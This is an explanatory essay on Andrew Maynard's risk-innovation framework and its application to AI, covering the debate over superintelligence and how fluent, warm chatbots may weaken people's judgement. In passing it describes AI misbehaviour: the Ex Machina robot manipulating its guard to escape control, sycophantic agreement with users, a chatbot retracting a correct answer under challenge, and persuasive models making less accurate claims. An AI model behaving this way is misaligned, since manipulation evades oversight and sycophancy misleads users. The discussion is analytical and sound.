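# Andrew Maynard on risk innovation and artificial intelligence

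## Who is Andrew Maynard, and what is risk innovation?

Andrew Maynard trained as a physicist and spent the first half of his career studying how very small airborne particles might harm the people who breathe them. He is now Professor of Advanced Technology Transitions at Arizona State University (ASU), where he studies how societies take up powerful new technologies, including artificial intelligence. Risk innovation is his name for approaching risk by identifying what people value and then what threatens it, including threats that nobody can yet measure.

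Maynard's career explains much of his approach to risk. His Arizona State University (ASU) staff profile, *Andrew Maynard*, begins with a physics degree at Birmingham and two years as a trainee manager at a water company. His entry on I'm a Scientist, a site where school pupils question researchers, adds that he was learning to manage a sewage works. He then completed a Cambridge doctorate on collecting and analysing ultrafine aerosols. From 1992 he worked for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and from 2000 he led the aerosol team at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US federal agency that researches workplace hazards. In 2005 he moved from the laboratory into policy as chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. Between 2006 and 2008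 he testified three times on nanotechnology before committees of the House of Representatives. He directed the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan from 2010 and joined ASU in 2015. In June 2026 the university's directory placed him in its School for the Future of Innovation in Society, but a profile from September lists him, with the same title, at its Thunderbird School of Global Management. The Thunderbird post is probably his current one, though ASU does not appear to have announced a move.

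Maynard writes for general readers as much as for specialists. His books include *Films from the Future* and, with Jeffrey Abbott, *AI and the Art of Being Human*. Since 2023 he has also published a weekly Substack newsletter, *The Future of Being Human*, which has more than 4,700 subscribers. Some terms recur in his writing about AI. A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.

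### The nanotube problem

Carbon nanotubes are hollow threads of carbon, thousands of times thinner than a hair. They are strong and conduct electricity well, so manufacturers wanted them for products ranging from batteries to sports equipment. Some are also long, thin and durable, much like asbestos fibres. Long asbestos fibres can lodge in the mesothelium, the tissue that lines the chest cavity, where immune cells fail to engulf them. Decades later, some people who inhaled them develop a cancer called mesothelioma.

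In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson, Maynard and colleagues tested the resemblance between nanotubes and asbestos in mice and published the result in *Nature Nanotechnology*. The paper is Maynard's most cited, with 2,868 citations by mid-2022 according to his Arizona State University profile. The team injected material into the abdominal cavity, because its lining is the same kind of tissue as the lining of the chest and is much easier to reach. Some mice received long nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long or short asbestos fibres, or carbon particles with no fibrous shape. When the researchers examined the animals a day and a week later, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas, small knots of immune cells around matter that the body cannot clear. Long asbestos fibres had caused much the same damage, while the short and tangled nanotubes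 had caused little.

This was a limited warning. Injection bypasses the lungs, so the experiment could not show whether nanotubes inhaled by workers reach the lining of the chest, or in what numbers. One week is too short for cancer to develop, and none of the mice developed it. The paper's title calls it a pilot study.

Conventional risk assessment needs two quantities: hazard, which is how much harm a substance does at a given dose, and exposure, which is how much of it people take in. Cyanide in a locked cupboard is a grave hazard but poses almost no risk while it stays there. An assessor works out how harm varies with dose, estimates the dose that workers or consumers receive, and uses the expected harm to set a limit. A regulator who read the paper in 2008 couldn't do this for nanotubes, because the mouse results only hinted at the hazard and there was little data on exposure. Maynard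 had worked on exposure too. In 2004 he and colleagues published measurements of the dust that escapes when people handle raw nanotube material, and in 2020 he was still co-writing a review of what was known about exposure at work. In the meantime, a regulator could wait for data while workers carried the risk, or restrict a useful material on suspicion, and conventional risk assessment offered no way to choose between the two.

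Maynard (2009) called nanotechnology a test case for other emerging technologies, and argued that if risk research and public engagement went wrong, society would lose the benefits as well. His later argument, which built on this experience, also concerns what conventional assessment leaves out. Such assessment usually counts damage to health, the environment or finances, so however good the data, it omits people's loss of privacy or of their sense of having a say. Better experiments could eventually establish whether inhaled nanotubes cause cancer, but toxicology could not establish whether people would trust the companies selling them. Risk innovation mostly addresses questions of trust, although Maynard started with questions like the one about cancer.

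### From a commentary to a toolkit

Maynard developed the idea publicly during 2015. In September, he argued in *For tech innovation to succeed, we need parallel innovation* (2015) that thinking about risk had to become as inventive as the technology. He opened with Google's announcement, a year earlier, of a pill that would release magnetic nanoparticles into the bloodstream to detect disease. A commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* the same year, "Why we need risk innovation", defined risk as "a threat to existing or future 'value'", where value is whatever matters to a person, an organisation or a society. He still uses this definition. That November he gave a seminar under the same title at the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO), an ASU policy centre. The announcement, CSPO's *Rethinking Science, Policy* (2015), described existing risk tools as "hopelessly outdated" in many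 cases. The main concern it raised was convergence, in which two technologies together fall outside the rules written for either, for example when AI-assisted biological design is combined with gene editing.

The definition includes future value, and in a 2016 essay for the World Economic Forum, Maynard pointed out that if a hoped-for benefit counts as value, then failing to develop a technology is also a risk. His example is autonomous vehicles, which could prevent a great deal of harm if they arrived and worked. The framework can therefore count against delaying a technology as easily as against launching it.

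Maynard's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (Arizona State University, 2020) traces the practical side of risk innovation to his teaching at Michigan, where entrepreneurial students faced social and political risks and had no tools for them. At ASU, he and colleagues launched a Risk Innovation Accelerator in 2017 and renamed it the Risk Innovation Nexus in 2019. A 2018 article, "It's time for tech startups and their funders to take 'orphan risks' seriously", was aimed at funders. An orphan risk is one that organisations tend to neglect because it is hard to quantify and nobody is clearly responsible for it. By November 2020 the Nexus's seed funding was running out, and Maynard left its tools online, free to use.

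### How the approach works

The simplest of those tools is the Risk Innovation Planner, a two-page worksheet that takes an hour or two to complete. Maynard (2023) reproduced all of it in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a talk discussed below.

The user first writes down three things that matter to the enterprise itself, three that matter to its investors, three for its customers and three for the community around it, and then circles the two or three most important. The enterprise looks beyond its own concerns partly out of self-interest. Maynard, Oye and colleagues explain this most clearly in *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application* (2024), where they argue that when a company threatens something its stakeholders care about, their reaction becomes a threat to the company. A firm can fail if people come to see its conduct as unethical, and other firms that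 use the same technology may fail too.

Next, the user looks for threats to the circled values, working from a list of 18 orphan risks in three groups. Social and ethical factors include ethics, perception, privacy, social justice and equity, social trends, and worldview. The unintended consequences of emerging technologies include loss of agency, effects on later generations, problems over a product's lifecycle, health and environmental damage, "black swan" events, which nobody foresees, and "co-opted tech", meaning technology that people use in ways its makers never intended. Organisations and systems covers governance and regulation, standards, geopolitics, reputation and trust, an organisation's own values and culture, and "bad actors", whose behaviour gives a whole technology a bad name. Maynard and colleagues say they drew the list from problems that technology start-ups and their founders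 struggle with. They also say it is not exhaustive, and hype, for example, has no entry of its own.

Users who find 18 categories too abstract can start from question cards. Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020) works through a card about how changing rules and norms on personal data could affect a business. A founder whose app collects data without any plan for it should look at six risks: governance and regulation, standards, reputation and trust, privacy, social trends, and loss of agency.

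The user then writes down specifically how each chosen risk threatens each chosen value. This is probably the most useful step, because it turns a general worry such as "reputation" into something a team can act on, such as "customers will leave if they learn that we sell their location." Finally, the user decides what to do first and enters a few actions for the next quarter in the Planner, with a note of what, why and how for each. Each action should be small enough to finish in two to four weeks, such as talking to a customer or drafting a policy. At the end of the quarter, the team reviews which actions were worth the effort and begins again.

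### Applying it to AI

Maynard brought the framework to AI in a CSPO talk in Washington on December 15, 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. His case for needing it compares how long a technology's harmful consequences take to appear with how long society takes to devise a remedy. For most of history, he argued in his slides, the first was far longer than the second (T<sub>consequences</sub> ≫ T<sub>innovation</sub>), so people could rely on trial and error, noticing the damage and then inventing a way out. With AI this might reverse, and new consequences might arrive before anyone has dealt with the old ones. He raised this as a question and estimated neither time, so it is more a reason for looking ahead than a finding about AI.

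In the talk, Maynard also distinguished "responsible AI" from responsible innovation, the practice of considering a technology's social effects, with the people affected, while it is still in development. His slides used a four-part framework published in 2013 by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, in which developers try to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include the public and other outsiders, and change course in response to what they learn. Maynard said there was a gap in both knowledge and practice between this tradition and responsible AI. According to *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, a January 2024 ASU News report, part of the reason is that computer scientists had played an outsized role in AI without adequately understanding the social consequences, whereas nanotechnology had involved philosophers and other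 academics as well as technologists.

For example, a company that builds a model to screen job applicants can test it for bias, document it and keep a person in charge of it. That would satisfy most published principles of responsible AI, even if the company never asked applicants whether they want software to screen them. Under responsible innovation, the company would ask them near the start, when the answer could still change the product.

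The slides' worked example is a hypothetical AI company controlled by a non-profit organisation, as OpenAI was at the time. The company values research excellence, safety and growth; its investors want financial returns and limited risk; customers want reliable and powerful tools; communities want fair access. The slides identify eight of the 18 orphan risks as relevant but do not rank them. The eight include loss of agency, organisational culture, and governance and regulation.

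They also include the claim that careless development threatens the value people have now, while slow or throttled development could threaten the value they hope to gain. Maynard's position therefore differs from both that of advocates of a pause and permissionless innovation, the view that new technologies should go ahead by default. One premise of the talk does not come from the framework. "We cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI," Maynard said, according to ASU News; people can only steer it. The slides list this as a base assumption. Someone could accept every step of the Planner and still think that transformative AI can be stopped.

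### An illustration: a companion app

This example is hypothetical and does not come from Maynard's work. A start-up is about to launch an AI companion, a chatbot that remembers its user and acts like a friend. A conventional assessment would depend on how much psychological harm an hour of use does and how many hours people will use it, but the firm knows neither before launch. A Planner for the product might look like this.

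| Party | What it values | What could threaten that | Orphan risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Company at any hour; secrecy for what they confide; their human friendships | Reliance that crowds out other people; a leak of intimate chats; the sudden loss of a companion when the firm retires a model | Loss of agency; privacy; product lifecycle |
| Investors | Growing subscriptions; long daily use | A new law on companion apps; a scandal involving a vulnerable user | Governance and regulation; reputation and trust |
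| Community | Safe children; neighbours who turn up for one another | Teenagers on a product meant for adults; a drift away from shared life | Ethics; social trends; health and environment |

Side by side, the rows show a conflict that a product team might otherwise never state. Investors want long daily use, which could lead users to lose friendships. The exercise also reveals the retirement problem, which a form about hazard and exposure would have no place for. The team could sensibly start by interviewing the heaviest users of the trial version and writing down, before launch, what happens to people's companions when the underlying model changes.

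The firm cannot use the exercise to estimate whether one user in ten or one in ten thousand will become dependent. The exercise also has no rule for which should take priority when the investors' row conflicts with the users' row.

### The biopreservation pilot

The fullest published test of the approach comes from a different field, the preservation of cells, tissues and whole organs. ATP-Bio, a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, develops ways to preserve them for much longer than is now possible. Keeping a donated heart usable for weeks would bring large benefits, but it would also greatly disrupt a transplant system designed for hearts that last only a few hours. Maynard and colleagues wanted to know whether risk innovation, until then used mainly by single start-ups, would help a community of organisations anticipate such problems.

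The researchers invited 18 of the centre's 36 partner organisations, including companies, non-profit bodies and government agencies. Sixteen took part and sent 17 people. Each person attended one of three 90-minute workshops, on food systems, human health or biodiversity, with four to eight people in each. After a short introduction, participants had 15 minutes to write down what the enterprise, its investors, its customers and affected communities value, with a menu of 73 suggestions to draw on. They had another 15 minutes to match those values with orphan risks. The researchers grouped the answers by theme, counted how often each risk came up and scaled the counts from 1 to 10 within each workshop. Three of them checked the results to reduce bias.

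Five risks scored at least 5 in all three workshops: ethics, perception, black swan events, governance and regulation, and reputation and trust. Ten risks scored above 5 in the health workshop, but only three did in the food workshop. Privacy mattered less in the biodiversity workshop than in the other two, and ethics stood out for all four stakeholder groups in the health workshop. The authors suspect that some participants used "black swan" as a catch-all for whatever they could not foresee. They also thought 90 minutes was too short.

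They conclude that the approach was "highly effective in providing insights", but add that they did not design the study to prove a positive impact. The caveat deserves more weight than the conclusion. No comparison group spent 90 minutes on an ordinary brainstorm, so we can't tell how much the orphan-risk list contributed. Participants chose from lists that the researchers gave them, and two of the people who developed or ran the method led the sessions. The scores count how often a handful of people picked a risk, but don't measure how likely or serious it is. Nobody checked whether any organisation did anything differently afterwards.

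Another difficulty is that the descriptions of what communities value came from representatives of the centre's partner organisations. A patient on a transplant waiting list might have written something else. Responsible innovation is meant to include the people affected, but a team can complete the Planner without meeting any of them.

### Mindset or method

The main objection to risk innovation is that it yields no probabilities or ranking, so a firm with twelve plausible threats and money to deal with two gets little help in choosing. It also depends on the firm's goodwill, or at least its enlightened self-interest. The Planner considers other people's values largely because those people can hurt the enterprise, and Maynard and colleagues describe its primary purpose as helping enterprises understand their own risks. If the people harmed are too few or too poor to hurt anyone's business,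 a user of the Planner can note the harm and do nothing about it.

Maynard had in effect answered the first half of this in 2018, at a conference on catastrophic risk organised by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. The centre's summary of his talk describes risk innovation as "more a mindset than a methodology". On that reading, it isn't meant to produce probabilities. It widens the list of things people worry about, and established tools can then do the measuring. The biopreservation paper likewise presents it as a complement to standards such as ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management. This seems a fair defence of the worksheet, but it also makes it harder to show that the approach works, because a mindset has no agreed output to check. Since 2018 the approach has also come to look a good deal like a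 methodology, with a fixed list, a planner and a workshop protocol.

The mindset reply does not address the problem of goodwill. For that, Maynard relies on "agile regulation", which he discussed alongside risk innovation in the 2023 talk. Regulators try out rules on a small scale, watch the results and revise the rules as the technology changes. Such a regulator could, for instance, require the maker of a companion app to report how many of its users are under age, whereas the Planner would only prompt the maker to think about the question.

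## How does Maynard judge the pursuit of AGI and superintelligence?

Maynard treats the pursuit of AGI much as he treats gene editing or nanotechnology. In each case, people are gaining the power to do something before they have decided whether to do it or who should have a say. He has defended those who warn about AI against the charge that they oppose progress, but he also said in his 2023 talk that nobody can stop transformative AI from emerging. A comparison with gene editing shows that these two positions are hard to reconcile.

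### Two films about AI

*Films from the Future* (Maynard, 2018) uses twelve science fiction films to introduce technologies and the moral questions they raise. In the chapter on *Jurassic Park*, for instance, Maynard discusses de-extinction, the attempt to bring back lost species, and asks whether scientists should do everything they are able to do. Cinema Without Borders described the book as using films as a road map for avoiding the pitfalls of new technologies. Maynard's blog, 2020 Science, calls *Transcendence* "not a great movie" but credits it with startling insights into how technologies are unfolding. Screenwriters choose events for their drama, however, so the vividness of a danger in a film is not evidence of how likely it is.

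Maynard uses *Ex Machina* (2014) to discuss superintelligence and AI that manipulates people. Nathan, the founder of a search company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to a remote estate to judge whether Ava, a humanoid robot, has a mind. Ava charms Caleb into helping her escape and leaves him locked inside. Nathan had expected her to try, because he was really testing whether she could use Caleb to get out. He had used Caleb's search history to design her to appeal to Caleb.

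The plot shows why manipulation and superintelligence are separate problems. Ava needs a good understanding of one lonely man who can open a door, but she does not have to outthink humanity. A system well short of superintelligence could therefore be dangerous if it could predict how the people guarding it would behave. Its safety would depend on their weaknesses as much as on its abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, now researches how AI systems might escape human control, so the concern is no longer limited to fiction. Maynard returned to AI's influence on human judgement in his 2026 work on trust.

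Maynard pairs the other film, *Transcendence* (2014), with Luddism, the opposition to new machines named after English workers who broke them. Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose wife uploads his mind to a computer after anti-technology radicals fatally wound him, and the uploaded mind rapidly grows more powerful. The same chapter covers forecasts of superintelligence and the extrapolation of exponential trends. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", based on an exponential trend that is already fifty years old.

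Forecasts like this are fragile because small errors compound. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup> in *t* years. Over twenty years, a doubling time of one year gives growth of about a million times, while a doubling time of eighteen months gives about ten thousand. A six-month error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 100. Another problem is that an exponential curve looks much like the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens when it reaches a limit, and it is seldom possible to tell the two apart from early data. The quantity that doubles in these forecasts is also usually computing power for a given price, which is not the same as intelligence.

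None of this implies that progress will be slow, and anyone who concluded that in 2018 would have been badly wrong. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of its problems, but scores rose steeply during 2025. Doubts about exponential trends are a good reason to distrust a precise date such as 2045, which could as easily be too late as too early.

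### Should innovators need permission?

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan builds Ava in private and answers to nobody. Few people would defend that, but many think inventors should not normally need official approval. Thierer (2016) sets out this view in full in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and should deal with other problems if they develop. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as restricting innovations until their developers can prove they will do no harm.

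Maynard took up the idea in a 2025 newsletter post, *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, which an ASU site attributes to the Future of Being Human initiative. He asks what could possibly go wrong as people "prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. The site files the post under Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the question seems to be a reply to the subtitle of Hoffman's book that year, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*.

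Maynard had given reasons to worry about AI a decade earlier, in an essay titled "If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in". He was replying to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which in December 2015 nominated Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates for a "Luddite Award" because they had voiced fears about AI. TechCentral republished the essay from The Conversation.

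The essay starts from two European Environment Agency reports, both called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which describe innovations such as asbestos that damaged lives because people ignored or overlooked early signs of harm. Maynard accepts that it is easy to argue that past inventions have still made the present better, "especially if you're privileged and well off". An average gain can hide harm to some people. He also doubts that the past is much of a guide, since AI, robotics and networked devices are converging in ways that make risks and benefits harder to foresee. He adds that a complex system is likely to look great until it fails. If so, a few years without an accident are weak evidence that a technology is safe, and people should ask what could go wrong before they proceed.

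Maynard's model was a summit on human gene editing that the US, Chinese and British science academies had convened that month. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to human DNA in the clinic until researchers had resolved the relevant safety issues and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Maynard called them responsible scientists. Complaints about name-calling continued after the award. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* presents a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, which found that some policymakers in the US and UK equate precaution with Luddism to advance a libertarian agenda.

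Maynard puts the point in terms of care in another post, which the Future of Being Human initiative lists as *The "hard" concept of care in technology innovation*. The post asks whether carelessness risks turning "us and our creations" into monsters. This question covers how people develop and use technologies, so it does not leave responsibility with companies alone.

Thierer's case rests on losses that are hard to see. The victims of a harmful product can complain, but people who would have benefited from a product that regulators blocked may never know. Thierer argues that a policy built around worst cases prevents the best cases from happening, and leaves the public with higher prices, poorer goods and slower growth. He also thinks that people mostly learn to live with a technology by using it. Through experience, including failures, they develop norms and fixes that no official could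 have designed beforehand. In his view, even a wise ethical principle can make a bad law. One of his examples is 23andMe, which the US Food and Drug Administration ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information from a $99 home genetic test.

Hoffman and Beato also argue in *Superagency* that when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at once, each benefits from the others' new powers as well as their own. A patient gains, for example, if the doctor has a better diagnostic tool. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, they think heavy regulation would shift AI development to less responsible actors rather than stop it. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, reported that Hoffman took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as proof that the US must stay ahead.

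The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Thierer says permissionless innovation is not an absolutist position and that precaution is sometimes necessary, if its supporters justify it with a rigorous benefit-cost analysis. Hoffman, according to Knowledge at Wharton, calls himself a "bloomer", who drives forward while tapping the brakes, rather than a "zoomer", who wants full speed. Maynard's framework accounts for the benefits that people lose through delay.

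They still disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and the answer ought to depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A city that regrets admitting Uber can change its rules a year later, but nobody could undo the loss of control over a superintelligence. Thierer could answer that this danger is hypothetical, and that the accurate warnings about asbestos don't show how many other warnings proved wrong. That is a fair point about most AI products. Users will usually notice if a drafting tool is bad and can stop using it, so allowing such tools by default seems reasonable. The argument is a much weaker defence of building superintelligence, because society has to survive its mistakes to learn from them.

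### Stopping, slowing and steering

In October 2025 a public statement, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Maynard endorsed nearly the same two conditions for heritable gene editing in 2015. Yet in 2023 he took it as given that transformative AI would arrive regardless, which raises the awkward question of why he treated the two technologies differently.

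He could reconcile the two on practical grounds. Clinical gene editing needs doctors and patients whom a government can supervise, whereas rival companies and states are competing to build AI. But then the case for steering AI rather than stopping it depends on the assumption that a ban is unworkable. That assumption is also broader than the proposal, because a ban on superintelligence would still allow much AI that could transform society without exceeding human ability across the board.

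In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, took a position between stopping and steering when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers accept that people cannot prevent superintelligence but think they can slow it down until the world is ready. Someone who shares Maynard's premise could therefore support a long delay. Under risk innovation, that person would have to weigh the delay against the value people lose by waiting, such as getting medical treatments years earlier, but the framework has no way to compare that loss with a lower chance of catastrophe.

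In his 2015 essay, Maynard defends Musk for raising the dangers of AI but does not estimate how large they are. He gives no date for AGI and no probability of extinction. Readers therefore cannot tell from the essay how much delay he would think worthwhile, though the omissions do not imply that he considers the risk small.

Maynard is more definite in the essay about OpenAI, which Musk had just helped to launch. He wrote that Musk was responding to his own fears by "in effect, accelerating the development of AI" in the hope that involving more people would make it more responsible. Maynard objected that this still treated more technology as the answer to technology's problems. This has probably held up best of his early judgements about AI, since OpenAI became one of the leading companies in the race to build AGI.

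### Loss of control and slow institutions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, has warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced systems. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) ranks that danger above all others because, without survival, "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless". Its author thinks human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

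People who worry most about losing control of AI would probably object that Maynard doesn't give extinction priority. In the Risk Innovation Planner, it might count as a "black swan" event, one of 18 orphan risks, although it would destroy everything that every party values. They would probably also object that he doesn't judge whether AI companies can be trusted to correct themselves. The Planner relies on people inside an organisation to notice a threat and act on it, and a company racing its rivals has strong reasons not to.

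Maynard's writing offers a partial reply. He remarks that complex systems look fine until they fail, which is a reason to take loss of control seriously before anyone has seen it happen. His longer list also includes harms, such as lost privacy or livelihoods, that could affect people well before any catastrophe. But the Planner does not rank risks, and if the chance of extinction is even a few per cent, that omission matters far more here than it does for a start-up.

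The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Maynard. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI will transform society slowly, however fast its capabilities improve, because people and organisations take time to change. Its overall approach to policy is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor might doubt Maynard's suggestion that the consequences of AI could emerge faster than society can remedy them. A hospital that needs years to reorganise around a new tool can use that time to notice mistakes. They might also find the Planner too limited, since a worksheet for start-ups cannot make a court or a school system more resilient.

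On institutions, Maynard can point to agile regulation, which would let governments revise rules as they learn. He has also written about the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Future of Being Human initiative lists the post *Exploring AI through cause-and-effect*, which introduces a new paper's framework for understanding how to govern them. Agents also matter to the disagreement about speed, because an agent with access to a company's payments or files can do damage in minutes, however slowly the company reorganises. The time available for remedies therefore depends partly on how much people allow agents to do without approval.

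## Can helpful and accurate AI still weaken people's judgement?

Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions helps only if that person notices when the agent is wrong, and Maynard suspects that people often won't. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) considers systems that their makers meant to be useful, unlike Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* who escapes by manipulating a lonely man. Maynard hypothesizes that the traits that make a chatbot helpful, such as fluency and warmth, also make people less wary, and that this could do harm even when the chatbot's answers are true. He posted the paper in January 2026 and revised it in May without changing the abstract.

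### Honest non-signals

Maynard builds on a 2010 paper by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues about epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people apply to what others tell them. On this account, people evaluate a claim while they are understanding it, watching for signs such as hesitation, a motive to mislead or a conflict with what they already know. Checking every claim thoroughly would take too much effort, so people look for reasons to doubt a claim rather than reasons to trust it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. They can therefore accept what a source tells them by default if it shows none of the usual warning signs.

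Maynard uses the term "honest non-signal" for a real trait of an AI system that does not carry the information it would carry in a person. For example, someone who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, but a language model produces polished sentences whether or not they are correct. The model's fluency is real, so it is not a lie, but readers can't use it to judge whether to believe the text.

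Honest non-signals also differ from what economists and biologists call cheap signals, such as advertising slogans. Anyone can call a product the best, and people discount the claim because they know it takes no effort to make and that the advertiser wants their money. A chatbot's answer takes just as little effort to produce, but it looks as if it took a person effort and expertise. It also fits the user's exact question, which in human conversation requires attention. The chatbot has no visible stake in whether the user believes it, though Maynard concedes that the company behind it may have one. Users who remembered that the company profits when they enjoy the answers might treat a chatbot's warmth much as they treat a salesperson's.

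Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose that 80% of people who know a subject speak fluently about it, as do 20% of people who don't. A listener who starts with an even chance that a speaker is reliable, and then hears fluent speech, should raise that chance to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose an AI is fluent 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Its fluency is then no evidence that it is right, so the listener's estimate of that chance should stay at 50%. A listener who applies the rule that works for people would put it at 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high.

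The error shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the listener knows this, the human rule raises confidence to about 97%, which is only 7 points too high. If the AI is always right, there is no error, so this kind of misplaced trust cannot make a perfectly accurate AI harmful. For that case, Maynard relies on the claim that people who lose the habit of evaluating answers because the answers are good may not start again when the answers are bad.

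In *Honest Non-Signals*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) adds an example from a conversation with Claude. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Mishra drew a version in which one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly identified it. When Mishra asked whether this wasn't the familiar illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were equal. A person who backs down has often reconsidered, but Mishra argues that the model apologised because apologies usually follow challenges in its training data, so the apology was no evidence about the circles. He wants teaching about AI to cover why people find such responses meaningful, as well as how the models work.

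### Four ways past people's doubts

Maynard describes four mechanisms and expects there are others. One is fluency, since psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, sometimes even when they know it is false. In much of that research, however, they made statements easier to process by repeating them, so a well-written paragraph that someone reads once may not have the same effect.

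AI can also weaken judgement by seeming warm and competent without the stakes a person would normally have. A friend who gives bad advice may lose the friendship, and a specialist may lose their reputation, but a chatbot can be endlessly kind without risking anything. Maynard adds that good experts reveal where their knowledge ends, as when a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist, whereas LLMs do not experience uncertainty and so "do not naturally signal it".

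That last claim now needs qualifying. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. In the firm's autumn 2026 figures, the rate ranges from 4% to 59% across models. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of questions correctly. If one guesses at 59% of the rest, about 63% of its answers are right. If the other guesses at 4%, about 96% are, so the fact that it gave an answer is good evidence that the answer is correct.

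Developers can evidently build models that decline to answer when they don't know, so overconfidence is not inherent to the technology. Maynard says that his argument concerns current ways of optimising AI and that other designs may be possible. The test addresses only part of his worry, because it counts refusals and a model could still word its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. Few users will know the rate for the model they are using.

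Accurate AI could weaken people's judgement mainly by evaluating things for them. People have long used notes and calculators to save mental effort, but they can now also ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or whether to trust a source. Students who ask a chatbot what a paper found still have to judge the answer. If they ask whether the paper is any good, they delegate that judgement too and get no practice at it, even if the advice is sound.

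The remaining mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Maynard cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that human raters and the automated systems trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Human flatterers usually have a motive that people watch for, but a chatbot that agrees because of its training has none to detect.

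### Why does AI persuade people?

In the January version, Maynard first cites *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people. He writes that AI messages changed attitudes significantly more than "human-written equivalents", but the researchers did not make that comparison. They had British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. In a further comparison, some participants instead read a 200-word message, also written by AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5.

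Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) offer better support for Maynard's argument in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which appeared two months after his paper. They point out that Hackenburg and colleagues had no human benchmark, and supply one. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, conversations with AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by about 14. But the video lasted a minute at most, and the typical conversation had seven turns, so the format may explain some of the gap.

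The explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues give for AI's persuasiveness also fits Maynard's hypothesis only loosely. They found that the number of checkable claims the AI made mattered most. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. On the simplest reading, people changed their minds because they heard what sounded like good reasons, which epistemic vigilance should allow. Chen and colleagues found that instructing OpenAI's models to use facts and evidence made them less persuasive, so the pattern may not be general.

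In a reading closer to Maynard's, participants may have taken the amount of information as a sign of expertise, as they reasonably might with a person. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in a nine-minute chat. Of those claims, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The experiment cannot separate the two readings, because the researchers did not vary how expert the AI seemed while keeping its claims the same. They had also told the models to persuade, and Maynard's paper excludes AI that people deliberately use for manipulation.

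Research on moral advice compares AI with human advisers more directly. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than LLMs but were equally persuaded by both. If AI had a special ability to bypass people's defences, one might expect it to persuade them more. But participants followed the AI more than their own ratings of it would justify. In another experiment, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with no reasons, while absurd reasons seemed to put people off. This is roughly what Maynard would predict if people check for reasons to doubt advice and otherwise accept it.

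### Following wrong answers

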